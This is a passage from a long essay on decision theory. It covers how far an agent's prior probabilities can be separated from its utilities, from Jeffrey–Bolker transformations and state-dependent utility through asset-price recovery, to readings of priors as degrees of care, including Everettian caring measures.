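But attitudes to risk are less fixed here than in Savage's theory. There, the rival descriptions of Mr Smith agreed on how risk-averse he was within each world that affected his choices, whereas the two agents here disagree. An even chance of the good or the bad world is worth only 2/3 to the second agent, so it would prefer the middling world. It is indifferent between "middling" and "bad or good" only because it thinks the good world is more likely than the bad one. Similarly, a commenter on a later post by Abram Demski pointed out that someone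 whose utility for M dollars is M/(1 + M), and who multiplies each probability by 1 + M and rescales the results to sum to 1, ranks everything like someone who values each dollar equally.

### Utility without bounds

If utility has neither an upper nor a lower bound, γ must be zero. Otherwise γU + δ would be negative in any world that is bad enough, if γ is positive, or good enough, if γ is negative. With γ at zero, the factor is δ in every world, so δ must be 1 and the new prior is the same as the old one.

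The prior isn't unique if utility is bounded on only one side. If utilities start at zero and rise without limit, γ can still be positive. The new utility U/(γU + δ) then never exceeds 1/γ, so an agent with unbounded utility can have the same preferences as a more optimistic agent with bounded utility. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes the uniqueness of the prior geometrically, using all the combinations of the agent's probability function and its probability-times-utility function that are never negative. If these combinations are all multiples of a single function, the prior is unique. If they form a two-dimensional family, the transformations above apply.

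It is doubtful that real agents have unbounded utility, and Savage's own theorem yields a bounded utility function. A comment under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions that we could also get a unique prior by taking as given both the agent's preferences and its judgements about which of two things is more likely. But this assumes that we have access to those judgements.

### Two measures and a rotation

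In 2009, Nesov proposed replacing the utility function with a second probability function, Q, which he called "shouldness". This idea fits Jeffrey's theory. Let Q(A) be the sum of probability times utility over the worlds in A. The utility of A is then Q(A)/P(A).

Demski, building on a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant, drew this as a diagram in which each proposition is an arrow from the origin. The arrow for A goes P(A) to the right and Q(A) up, so its slope is the utility of A. If A and B can't both be true, laying their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". In the example above, the arrows for the bad, middling and good worlds are (1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The new agent replaces P by ½P + ½Q and keeps Q, so its arrows are (1/6, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 2/3).

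Any stretching, slanting or turning of the diagram preserves the order of the slopes, provided it doesn't produce a mirror image and every arrow still points to the right. These changes are the Jeffrey–Bolker transformations again. Demski called the turning a "rotation" and illustrated it with a traveller at a fork in the road. In L-world the left path leads to a rich city and the right path to bandits. In R-world the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller thinks the two worlds are equally likely, and for the sake of the example is equally likely to take either path. Rotating the arrows by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities gives these numbers:

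| | L-world, left | L-world, right | R-world, left | R-world, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Old utility | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| New probability | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| New utility | 3.73 | −0.27 | 0.06 | 1.51 |

Going left was worth 0.25 and going right −0.25, and they are now worth 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But his new beliefs are odd, because he expects to take the wrong path whichever way he goes. He thinks that if he goes left, there is a 75 per cent chance that he is in R-world, where left is wrong, and that if he goes right, there is a 69 per cent chance that he is in L-world, where right is wrong. His utilities compensate for these beliefs.

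### Is it still probability?

Some of Nesov's readers thought he had only relabelled the standard formula. One complained that he had combined utility with probability, called the result "probability", and then said that one couldn't find it without knowing one's values. Nesov answered that the transformation was simple but that he found it conceptually interesting. A commenter on Demski's post objected that, if one starts with preferences alone and writes them as a ratio, the denominator is a probability only in name.

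The charge of relabelling seems too strong for Jeffrey's theory. All the priors that fit an agent's preferences agree on the relative probabilities of equally good propositions, and Eve's two messages show how preferences can reveal these. Nesov also pointed out that one can't fix a prior and then fit any preferences by choosing utilities. Suppose a, b and c are equally probable, and an agent prefers a to b and b to c. It must then prefer "a or c" to "b or c". If it prefers "b or c" instead, no utilities will fit its preferences with the uniform prior. But probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 would fit, because "b or c" is then worth 1.33 and "a or c" only 0.75.

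One reader replied that this restriction matters only if the agent's preferences cover enough propositions. If "b or c" doesn't correspond to anything the agent can do, its choices may still fit the uniform prior. Nesov agreed that this could happen but said it wasn't guaranteed. The reader's point seems right for anyone who observes only an agent's choices. It also shows how much Jeffrey's theory relies on preferences the agent may never act on.

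Another reader of Demski's post suggested that requiring all arrows to point to the right restores the distinction between probability and utility, since the boundary of the permitted region shows which direction is probability. Demski replied that there are generally several such boundaries, each with its own direction for probability. The reader is right, though, if utility is unbounded both above and below, because then only one boundary is possible.

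The rotation makes the traveller's choice of path evidence about which world he is in. One commenter couldn't see how this correlation could arise. Another argued that a traveller who thinks the worlds are equally likely and independent of his choice must give "left in L-world" and "left in R-world" the same probability, which the rotated traveller doesn't. Demski accepted that the correlation was peculiar but said that it follows from the axioms, and that theories such as Savage's were "cheating to rule it out".

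The second commenter's constraint is strong. Suppose a bet on a fair coin is worth 2 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and we apply the factors ½U + ½ from the earlier example. The new agent then gives itself a 75 per cent chance of winning whether it bets on heads or tails. Its views are consistent only because it treats its choice of side as evidence about the toss. If we insist that the choice has no bearing on the toss, γ has to be zero and the prior can't change at all.

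Samet and Schmeidler prove a general result of this kind. They consider many acts, each with its own assignment of consequences to worlds, and require the agent to judge relative likelihoods the same way whichever act it has taken. Given two further conditions of consistency between acts, exactly one prior fits, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Their proof assumes, as Savage's does, that a consequence is equally good wherever it occurs. But in their theory the agent's preferences can show whether this is true, because the agent ranks pieces of news as well as acts. The downhearted Mr Smith could say whether he would rather learn that he has won $100 and his wife has lived, or that he has won $100 and she has died. No bet could reveal that preference, so the theorist would have to ask him. Samet and Schmeidler accept that rankings of news aren't data about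 choice, but argue that economists can use them anyway. They mention people's reports about their own lives, and also brain recordings that predict which products people will later choose.

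## What evidence could separate a belief from a weight?

Preferences about news are one way to find out how much more a dollar is worth to an agent in one world than in another. Bets reveal the products of probability and utility, so an observer who knew these relative values could divide them out to get the probabilities. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) lists several kinds of extra data that economists have tried, including preferences under stated probabilities and the agent's own influence over events.

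Wakker and Zank prefer not to split the products because they think the split has little significance, and they show that an agent can update on evidence without a separate prior. That may be enough for predicting bets, but it doesn't help Mrs Smith, who wants to know her chances. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives a public health example. People may leave their seat belts off because belts are uncomfortable or because they think only reckless drivers crash. A government should redesign the belts in the first case and publish accident figures in the second.

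### Preferences under stated probabilities

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, consider a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or at home on television, but doesn't know whether it will rain. Before hearing the forecast, he can say what he would do if it gave a 15 per cent chance of rain. He might plan to stay at home unless the chance is below 10 per cent. His answers use the forecaster's probability in place of his own, so they depend only on how much he would enjoy each option with and without rain.

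Karni and Schmeidler assume that the agent can rank all lotteries in which the chances are given and each prize comes with a world attached. They also assume that he ranks ordinary acts using his own beliefs. Their consistency axiom requires that if two acts differ in only one world, and that world matters to his choices, he ranks them as he ranks the matching lotteries.

The proof is short. Let v(w,x) be the product of probability and utility for prize x in world w, which we get from the ranking of acts, and let u(w,x) be the utility we get from the lotteries. Within any one world the two functions order all gambles alike, so they can differ only in scale and by a constant:

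v(w,x) = r(w)u(w,x) + d(w).

The number r(w) is what remains of the product once the utility has been taken out, so the probability is

P(w) = r(w) / Σ r(w).

The downhearted Mr Smith's bets suggested odds of 2 to 1 on his wife's survival. The products of probability and utility are 0.5 per dollar if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. The theorist asks him to imagine that a fair coin will decide whether she lives. He is then indifferent between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. Since the two outcomes are equally likely in this imagined case, a dollar must be worth twice as much to him if she lives. Setting those utilities at 1 and 0.5 and dividing the original products by them gives 0.5 for each outcome, so he thinks her chances are even.

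The method also works for the cautious husband and the ascetic one. It would even work for a man who values $x at x, −x, √x and −√x in four different events, a case for which Baccelli knows of no theorem that relies on ordinary choices alone. It gives only a partial answer for the devastated husband. If he ignores money after his wife's death in his real bets but would care about it in the imagined lotteries, he must give her death zero probability. If he wouldn't care about it in the lotteries either, the theorist learns that his indifference comes from his values, but not how likely he thinks her death is. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), a later generalisation of the theorem, accordingly makes the probabilities unique only across worlds where the agent prefers some prizes to others.

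It matters how many stated probabilities the theorist asks about. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with his preferences under a single hypothetical distribution. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker, 1987) described this as recovering the probabilities uniquely. But *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) objects that the choice of distribution is arbitrary and that the answer may depend on it.

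For example, suppose that when Mr Smith imagines a 50 per cent chance of survival, a dollar is worth twice as much to him if his wife lives, but that when he imagines a 10 per cent chance he has resigned himself to losing her, and a dollar is worth the same either way. The first set of answers implies that he really gives her a chance of 1/2, and the second implies 2/3. Karni and Schmeidler's axioms exclude this pattern, because they cover all stated distributions at once and a single utility function has to fit them all. Karni and Mongin add that the resulting probabilities can differ from the standard ones even when the agent's preferences look independent of the state, and that in such cases the standard ones are wrong about his beliefs. (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane end their 1990 paper with a theorem of a similar kind, in which an auxiliary experiment with stated probabilities chooses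 the state.)

The main objection is that some of these preferences concern choices no one could be offered. Baccelli sorts the preferences by the probabilities they involve. When two lotteries both use Mr Smith's actual belief, he could act on his preference between them. When both use some other probability, his preference is the choice he would make if he believed something else. But Karni and Schmeidler also need him to compare lotteries with different probabilities, such as $100 with his wife certain to live and nothing with his wife certain to die. Baccelli calls that choice impossible. Each option is still possible by itself, unlike the acts Savage needed.

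Karni and Schmeidler admit that such choices are hard to imagine, but they deny that the comparisons are far-fetched. They point out that someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land is choosing between different chances of staying alive. That reply seems fair for the traveller, but in Mr Smith's case the theorist has to assume that the grief Smith imagines in the lottery is the grief he would feel, and that he accepts the imaginary coin's stated odds. If either assumption fails, the utilities from the lotteries are not the ones behind his bets, and the division gives the wrong probability.

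### Agents who can change the odds

The traveller reveals his preference because he can alter the probabilities. The gardener could alter them too, and reweighting changed the advice in that case because Z(a) varied between acts. Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 that an observer could use this kind of influence, which economists call moral hazard, to identify beliefs and utilities together. His standard example, as Baccelli reports it, is an archer who bets on his own shots. If someone offers the archer $100 for missing the target, he can miss on purpose, so an observer can't reliably infer from his willingness to accept the bet how good a shot he thinks he is.

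The same trick can reveal what the archer believes. Suppose he hits the target 80 per cent of the time when he tries and never when he aims wide, and that a dollar is worth half as much to him after a miss because missing upsets him. We can't see where he aims, only which pairs of payments he prefers, one for a hit and one for a miss. While he is trying to hit, an extra dollar for a hit is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to him, and one for a miss is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. He would therefore give up $8 of the payment for a miss to add $1 to the payment for a hit. An observer who took him for an ordinary bettor, who values a dollar equally either way, would infer that he expects to hit about 89 per cent of the time.

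Suppose a miss pays $100 and the payment for a hit slowly rises. The increase matters to him only above $50, because below that he will aim wide and collect the $100 anyway. At $50 he doesn't mind whether he hits or misses, so $50 after a hit is worth as much to him as $100 after a miss. If a miss pays $200, the threshold is $100. A dollar after a hit is therefore worth two after a miss, and dividing the odds of 8 to 1 by 2 gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent.

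The observer needs two thresholds because aiming carefully may be tiring. If the effort lowers the archer's utility by 8 units, the thresholds rise to $60 and $110, but they are still $50 apart and the exchange rate remains 2 to 1.

An archer of this kind also prefers to know the terms before he shoots. Suppose a coin toss decides whether he gets $100 for a hit or for a miss. If he learns the result before shooting, he can aim accordingly, and the bet is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65. If he learns it only afterwards, his best option is to try to hit, which is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 25 = 45. Someone with no influence over the outcome would not care when he learned the result, so a preference for learning it early is a sign of influence.

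In *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, Drèze and Rustichini (2000) state the general result that an agent who can influence events behaves as if it could choose its probabilities from a certain set. It picks those that maximise its expected utility. The archer's set contains every chance of hitting from 0 to 80 per cent. Choices identify the whole set if it is full-dimensional (roughly, if the agent can shift the odds in every direction). Otherwise they identify only part of it, and Drèze and Rustichini suggest going back to hypothetical preferences for the rest. The archer can't affect the weather, for instance, so we can't learn from his aim whether a dollar is worth more to him in the rain.

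Baccelli doubts that influence can be a general remedy, because we also want to know the beliefs of people who have none. Mr Smith has no influence over the operation, and an expert on the economy may have none over the next recession. Baccelli also points out that the archer's two habits, missing on purpose and being a bad loser who doesn't care what he wins after a miss, are unrelated. In a later paper on betting under moral hazard, Baccelli (2019) concludes that even when an agent has influence, it isn't in general enough to identify the agent's beliefs.

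Within its limits, though, the approach uses real choices, and it has attracted people who dislike Savage's assumption of constant utility. Karni, whose own theory gives the agent explicit actions, bets and signals, complains that imposing such restrictions for mathematical elegance "is not good scholarship". He also objects on practical grounds. An insurer who wants to predict how a customer will respond to a policy that rewards careful driving may need more than the products of probability and utility, because careful driving changes the probability but not the utility.

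### Decision rules that are not linear

If Mr Smith does not maximise expected utility, that could also help the theorist separate his beliefs from his weights. Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld give an example with two states, two decisions and two currencies. A unit of the second currency is worth half a unit of the first in state 1 and two units of the first in state 2. The table shows the loss from each decision.

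| | State 1, first currency | State 2, first currency | State 1, second currency | State 2, second currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision a | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

An agent that minimises its largest possible loss chooses b if it counts losses in the first currency, because b's worst loss is then 1 and a's is 2. If it counts losses in the second currency, it chooses a, because a's worst loss is then 1 and b's is 2. A single choice therefore shows which currency the agent treats as having constant value.

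An agent who minimises expected loss doesn't reveal its odds or its currency by its choice. With even odds and the first currency, it expects to lose 1.25 from a and 1 from b. With odds of 1 to 4 and the second currency, it expects to lose 1 from a and 0.8 from b. It chooses b both times, because the change in the odds makes up for the change of currency. An agent who looks only at the worst case doesn't use odds, so it can't make up for the change of currency in this way.

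Mononen generalises this to agents who are unsure of the probabilities. Under the best-known rule for such agents, maxmin expected utility, an agent has a set of probability functions instead of one, and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Mononen's example is a customer buying health insurance. In the extreme case where her set contains every probability of injury from 0 to 1, she judges each policy only by how well off she would be in the worse state, injury or health. If she can buy any amount of cover, she buys just enough to make the two states equally good, so her purchase shows how much money when injured is as good for her as a given amount when healthy.

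Less extreme caution works too. Suppose the customer thinks her chance of injury is between 30 and 60 per cent, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her if she is injured. Her expected utility is lowest at 60 per cent when she would be worse off injured, and at 30 per cent when she would be worse off healthy.

| | Value of $1 if injured | Value of $1 if healthy | Rate of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
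| Worse off injured | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 3 to 1 |
| Worse off healthy | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 6 to 7 |

The rate jumps where the two states are equally good, which in this example happens when she would have twice as much money if healthy as if injured. An observer who finds the jump learns that a dollar is worth twice as much to her after an injury. Dividing both rates by 2 gives odds of 3 to 2 and 3 to 7, which match her original probabilities of 60 and 30 per cent.

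The archer's threshold was the same kind of jump. He acts on the most favourable probability available to him and the customer acts on the least favourable, and both switch probabilities at the point where they don't care which state occurs. Reweighting fails in both cases because each probability function in the set would need its own normalising factor Z, as each of the gardener's acts did, and dividing by different factors can change which function gives the lowest value. An agent with a single prior never switches, so its preferences contain no such jump.

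Mononen proves that the probabilities and the differences in utility between worlds are fully identified exactly when the agent's uncertainty is full-dimensional. Suppose an agent is indifferent between acts f and g, and remains so whatever third act we mix into both in the same proportion. Then swapping f for g never hedges against its uncertainty. Full-dimensional uncertainty requires that this happen only when f and g are equally good in every world. If f were better in one world and worse in another, an agent unsure of the relative odds of those worlds would stop being indifferent when some third act was mixed in.

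The theorem covers a large family of rules, including some that combine caution with optimism. Under the broadest rule, the absolute levels of utility remain unknown because the agent can add a separate allowance for each world, like the archer's effort. As with the archer, a second purchase at a different level of wealth reveals the differences in utility.

Mononen concludes that the familiar impossibility is "only a knife-edge case" that arises because expected utility is linear. This is true mathematically, since a set containing one probability function is a very special set, but the result's usefulness depends on the agent. Many people seem averse to unknown odds, and for them the result helps without requiring imaginary lotteries. However, many decision theorists regard expected utility as the correct rule, and the impossibility still applies to an agent that follows it. The method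 also recovers only the range of probabilities that the agent takes seriously, and the observer must know which family of rules the agent follows to interpret a jump. Baccelli has also come to think that some models of belief are less exposed to the problem than others, and that one can argue it is solvable even for agents with no influence over events.

### Beliefs in asset prices

Financial economists meet the problem whenever they try to read investors' expectations from prices. Suppose the economy is booming, and next year will bring either another boom or a recession. An investor can buy one security that pays $1 only after a boom and another that pays $1 only after a recession. She keeps buying each until the utility she gives up today by paying for a little more of it equals the utility she expects to gain from it. Let m(w) be the value to her of an extra dollar in world w next year,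 compared with an extra dollar today. Then the price of $1 in world w is

q(w) = P(w)m(w).

If she gives recession a 20 per cent chance and m is 0.9 in a boom and 1.125 in a recession, the two securities cost 0.8 × 0.9 = $0.72 and 0.2 × 1.125 = $0.225. Together they pay $1 whatever happens, so a safe dollar next year costs $0.945 today. Dividing each price by this total gives the risk-neutral probabilities, 76.2 per cent for a boom and 23.8 per cent for a recession. They are called risk-neutral because an investor who valued dollars equally in both worlds would need these beliefs to pay these prices.

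This is the exchange formula, where m(w) is the reweighting factor and Z is the price of a safe dollar. The prices therefore fit a belief that the chance of recession is 20 per cent as well as a belief that it is 23.8 per cent.

In *The Recovery Theorem* (2015), Stephen Ross argued that prices can reveal investors' beliefs after all, if we have enough of them and the factors have a particular form. He assumed that the economy moves between a fixed list of states with unchanging probabilities, and that apart from a constant discount δ the value of a dollar depends only on the current state. Suppose we also know what the two securities would cost if the economy were in recession today. (Ross works out such prices from options that expire at different dates.)

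| State today | Price of $1 after a boom | Price of $1 after a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.72 | 0.225 |
| Recession | 0.36 | 0.45 |

There are four prices and four unknowns, namely the chance of recession after a boom, the chance of recession after a recession, the discount δ, and the value of a dollar in a boom relative to a recession, which we can call z. Each price is a probability times δ times the ratio of a dollar's value in next year's state to its value in today's. Since the probabilities in each row must add to one, we get

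0.72 + 0.225z = δ and 0.36 + 0.45z = δz.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives z² + 1.2z − 1.6 = 0, so z is either 0.8 or −2. A dollar can't have a negative value, so z is 0.8 and δ is 0.9. The chance of recession is 0.225 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 20 per cent after a boom and 0.45 / 0.9 = 50 per cent after a recession. With more states the algebra is longer, but the Perron–Frobenius theorem for matrices of positive numbers guarantees that exactly one solution has only positive values.

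Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, in *Misspecified Recovery* (2016), object to the assumption about the value of a dollar. A recession may do lasting damage, so that people who have just entered one expect to be permanently poorer. The value of a dollar then depends on the change in the economy as well as on its current state. In the example, investors in a boom might give recession only a 10 per cent chance but value a dollar at 2.25 if recession comes and at 0.8 if it doesn't. The prices are 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.225 and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as before, so Ross's method still returns a 20 per cent chance of recession. The method counts part of the investors' fear of a lasting loss as a belief that the loss is more likely. *Misspecified Recovery* shows that many standard models of asset prices contain a long-run component of this sort, large enough to matter.

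Jackwerth and Menner tested the theorem in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem Work Empirically?* (2020), using options on the S&P 500 index. The probabilities they recovered were incompatible with the returns that followed, and did not predict returns or how much they varied. This is evidence against using the method to forecast, but weaker evidence about whether it recovers what investors believe, because investors could also have been wrong about the returns.

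## Are prior probabilities beliefs or degrees of care?

Ross's equations, like the archer's thresholds and the football fan's plans, are ways of finding the belief behind a choice, and they assume that there is one. This is easy to accept when an investor who has lived through recessions thinks about next year's economy, but harder to accept for a prior over whole worlds, which the agent must hold before it has seen anything.

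### Four readings of a prior

Wei Dai, who wrote *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, considers four things such a prior could mean in another essay, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*.

| Which possible worlds are real? | What the prior measures | Dai's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief about which world is real | We know nothing about what picks the real world, and as most possible worlds are lifeless, we would be very lucky to be alive |
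| All of them | Belief about which world one is in | Before observing anything, one has no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All, but to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much one cares about each world | It seems arbitrary which worlds one cares about |

The weights can't all be equal because infinitely many equal probabilities don't add up to one. A reader suggested spreading the probability evenly over a continuous range, but another pointed out that "evenly" then depends on how one measures the range. Suppose every world has a label x between 0 and 1. Spreading the probability evenly over x gives 50 per cent to the worlds with x below one half. Spreading it evenly over x² gives those same worlds 25 per cent.

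The universal prior, a full version of the simplicity prior, has a similar problem. It treats the history of the world as the output of a random string of bits run as a program on a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. A world whose shortest program is n bits long gets a weight of roughly 1/2ⁿ. But that length depends on the machine. If world A needs 10 bits and world B needs 17 on one machine, A is 2⁷ = 128 times as likely as B. On a machine where the lengths are reversed, B is 128 times as likely.

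Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so the weights from two machines never differ by more than a fixed factor. Evidence can eventually outweigh that factor, but only between worlds that predict different observations. If A and B agree on everything the agent will ever see, the choice of machine permanently fixes their relative odds. Dai asks where the information about which machine to use could have come from, if the prior should represent total ignorance. Evolution might have built it into our genes, but Dai replies that we can trust evolution on this only to the extent that it works like conditioning. Our inborn prior would then be evolution's posterior, and the same question would arise about the prior that evolution started from.

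These difficulties lead Dai towards the caring reading, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. On that reading, choosing a machine is like choosing a utility function, and nobody expects a neutral way to do that. He admits that this may only add another hard problem about values to those we already have, and that it may never be solved.

### What caring about a world means

One reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked how to translate a 50 per cent chance of heads into degrees of care. The answer was that you care equally about your selves who see heads and those who see tails. If you didn't care what happened to you after seeing heads, you would give tails a probability of one and wouldn't mind being wrong in about half the worlds.

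Another reader called this bizarre, since people who care about living until tomorrow don't normally give death a probability of zero. If they did, they would be willing to step in front of a bus. This objection seems to confuse caring about a world with liking what happens there. The weight measures only how much the difference between acts in a world counts toward the choice. Someone who wants to live avoids stepping into the road because he cares about the worlds where a bus is coming and has a great deal at stake in them.

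It is less clear how degrees of care should respond to evidence. If an altruist sees a coin land tails but still cares about people in the worlds where it landed heads, what does her new probability of one for tails mean? The reader who raised this question suggested that a probability also reflects how much one can influence a world. That seems right, because nothing she does after seeing tails can affect the heads worlds. They therefore add the same amount to the score of every act, and she can leave them out of the calculation and still care about them.

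Dai connects this with updateless decision theory, his proposal that an agent should choose a whole policy by its original prior and never condition. He regards conditioning as an approximation that works in most situations, as it did when the walker who conditioned at the door did the same thing as the walker who planned the night before. It fails if, for example, someone in the heads worlds rewards the altruist according to what they predict she would do after tails. Her act after seeing tails then affects the heads worlds, and if she still cares about those worlds, she has a reason to consider that effect.

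### Why not care only about pleasant worlds?

The longest argument in the comments under Dai's essay is about wishful thinking. The simplicity prior that scientists use allows horrible things to happen to us. One critic asked why, if no fact determines which world is real, we shouldn't adopt a prior under which everything works out well. He gets what he wants without trying in infinitely many worlds, so he asked why he should worry about the difficult ones.

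Defenders of the caring reading answered that caring less about a bad world does not improve it. They also argued that people can't choose a prior because it is comforting, since the prior expresses what they already care about. They compared this to a utility function, noting that nobody decides to assign infinite utility to everything just to make life seem wonderful.

Easy worlds, where the critic wins whatever he does, have no effect on his choice because he has nothing at stake in them. He could give them 99.9 per cent of the weight and still act like someone who ignores them. A wishful prior does harm only if it favours worlds where some particular act brings the reward, as in the critic's example of a world where you get what you want in proportion to how much of your skin you cover in red paint. An ordinary agent turned down the lottery ticket because it was worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.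 Someone who cares twenty times as much about the worlds where the ticket wins will buy it, because the prize now counts for 2 against a cost of about 1.

The defenders' best reply was a thought experiment. Suppose someone gave you a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If you would carry on much as before instead of putting all your money into lottery tickets, they suggested, you already care more about simple worlds. The critic conceded this was a good point. But someone might carry on because he still expects, in the ordinary sense, to lose his money. And if someone else would buy the tickets, the thought experiment gives him no reason not to.

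The critic also objected that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger, and it had failed. Another reader asked whether, if priors are degrees of care, it means anything that his coins have landed heads about half the time.

Conditioning can answer part of this, since a failed wish rules out the worlds where wishes always work. But it doesn't rule out worlds where they start working tomorrow. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.1 to worlds where wishes never work, 0.1 to worlds where they always do, and 0.8 to worlds where they start tomorrow. After a lifetime of failed wishes, the weights are 1/9 for never and 8/9 for tomorrow. Tomorrow is still weighted eight times as heavily as never, because the failures were equally likely in both kinds of world.

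This is the old problem of induction, and it arises on all of Dai's readings. If this man's prior is a belief, we can say that it is unreasonable and that he will probably be disappointed. If it is a degree of care, we can only say that he has unusual values. One suggestion in the thread was that our confidence in simple patterns may be how caring about simple worlds "could feel from the inside". That describes the confidence but doesn't justify it. It also doesn't explain why the critic's memories are so orderly, when on the caring reading there are equally real people whose memories are chaotic. This seems to be that reading's weakest point.

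### Branches that all happen

Dai simply supposes that every possible world is real. Some physicists and philosophers believe something similar about a smaller set of worlds, for reasons that come from quantum mechanics. In the interpretation Hugh Everett published in 1957, a measurement with several possible outcomes splits the world into branches, and each outcome happens in some of them. Each branch has a weight, which is the squared magnitude of a number called its amplitude. The Born rule of textbook quantum mechanics treats this weight as the outcome's probability. But if every outcome is certain to happen in some branch, it isn't clear what the weight is a probability of.

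In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2004) answers that a branch's weight is the degree to which a rational person cares about that future branch. Greaves calls this a caring measure. In her example, someone who hates olives must decide whether to sign a form before a measurement of a particle's spin. If she signs, her successor who sees "up" must eat olives, and her successor who sees "down" gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1, and the "down" branch has a weight of 0.7. Signing then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not signing scores 0. She signs because she cares more about the successor who gets chocolate. She isn't uncertain about anything, since she knows that both outcomes will happen.

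The calculation is the same as for a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of chocolate. But in Greaves's proposal, unlike Dai's, physics provides the weights, and the agent still needs ordinary beliefs about whether the physics is true. This raises the problem of how any observation can support a theory that implies everything possible happens. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) warns that if a result supported the theory merely by occurring in some branch of tiny weight, every anomaly would be "evidentially cheap".

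Greaves proposes that the caring measure also serves as a probability here. Before a measurement, it fixes the odds at which the agent will bet on each outcome. If she then changes her confidence in a theory other than by conditioning, someone can offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that will lose her money on every branch. Greaves calls this conjecture plausible but unproved. The betting argument does not work, for instance, against an agent who insists that the outcomes are irrelevant and never changes her confidence.

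It is also not obvious why anyone should care about successors in proportion to their weight. All of them are equally real, so perhaps one should care about them equally. David Deutsch and David Wallace have tried to prove from axioms of rational choice that care should be proportional to weight. Suppose "up" has a weight of 1/3 and "down" 2/3. One can measure the spin through a second system so that there are three branches of equal weight, one with "up" and two with "down". By symmetry, one should care equally about those three branches, and therefore twice as much about "down" as about "up". Deutsch and Wallace then assume that it doesn't matter how one performs a measurement, so the same ratio must hold for a direct measurement with only two branches.

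Greaves notes that a believer in equal care will reject that last step. He cares about how many successors he has, so he divides his care 1/2 and 1/2 for the direct measurement and 1/3 and 2/3 for the indirect one. She replies that nobody can count the branches, because the boundaries between them are only approximate. Slightly different ways of drawing them give very different numbers of branches but don't change the total weight for each outcome. She doesn't think this completes the proof, and instead accepts caring by weight as a basic principle, like caring about one's own future. A person who doesn't care about her future self isn't contradicting herself either, but the rest of us don't regard that as a reason to stop caring about ours.

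Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, agrees that Greaves's version is the best available but thinks it fails. If all the branches are real, a person can have preferences about the whole collection, and rationality doesn't require that they take the form of a weighted sum. He imagines losing a leg to a shark. A hospital offers to copy his other leg, at a small risk to himself, and he gladly accepts. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. He is much less happy with this, and hearing that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't help.

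Suppose one option is worth 5 on every branch, while another is worth 6 on branches with 99 per cent of the weight and −50 on the rest. The second has the higher weighted sum, 5.94 − 0.5 = 5.44 against 5. If there is only one world, the second option is a reasonable risk. Price thinks the case is different when the person at −50 is certain to exist, much as we don't normally think it right to injure one person badly for small benefits to many others. He suggests that someone who believed in the branches might set a minimum outcome for all their successors, or might buy lottery tickets, at a trivial cost to most successors, to make sure that one successor wins the jackpot.

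This last preference breaks the independence axiom, because how much he wants a win in one branch depends on whether he wins in another. No caring measure can represent it, so there is no weight to move between the prior and the utility function. Price's objection therefore applies to Dai's reading as well as to Greaves's. It makes sense that what I want in one possible world shouldn't depend on what happens in the others if the others don't exist, but this needs an argument if they all do. Dai thinks that independence "definitely doesn't apply" to uncertainty about one's own location.

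Supporters of the Everett interpretation disagree about whether it leaves any probability in the physics. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) treats it as an account of what objective probability is, but notes that some supporters hold a "disappearance theory of chance", on which probability exists only in people's preferences, degrees of confidence or a caring measure. It objects that a view without probability can hardly be an interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is stated in terms of probability. *Two dogmas about quantum mechanics* (2007) argues that supporters still have to explain how caring makes sense when all alternatives occur, and how a feature of the physical state governs what a rational agent cares about. Greaves's comparison with self-interest is probably the best answer so far, though it amounts to saying that some things can't be explained further.

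### Beliefs that aim at the truth

The main alternative to the caring reading is that a degree of belief, or credence, is a state of mind that can be closer to or further from the truth, whatever the person wants. James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument supports this view by deriving the laws of probability without reference to choices. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, which add to more than 1. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and add the results.

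| Credences in rain and no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
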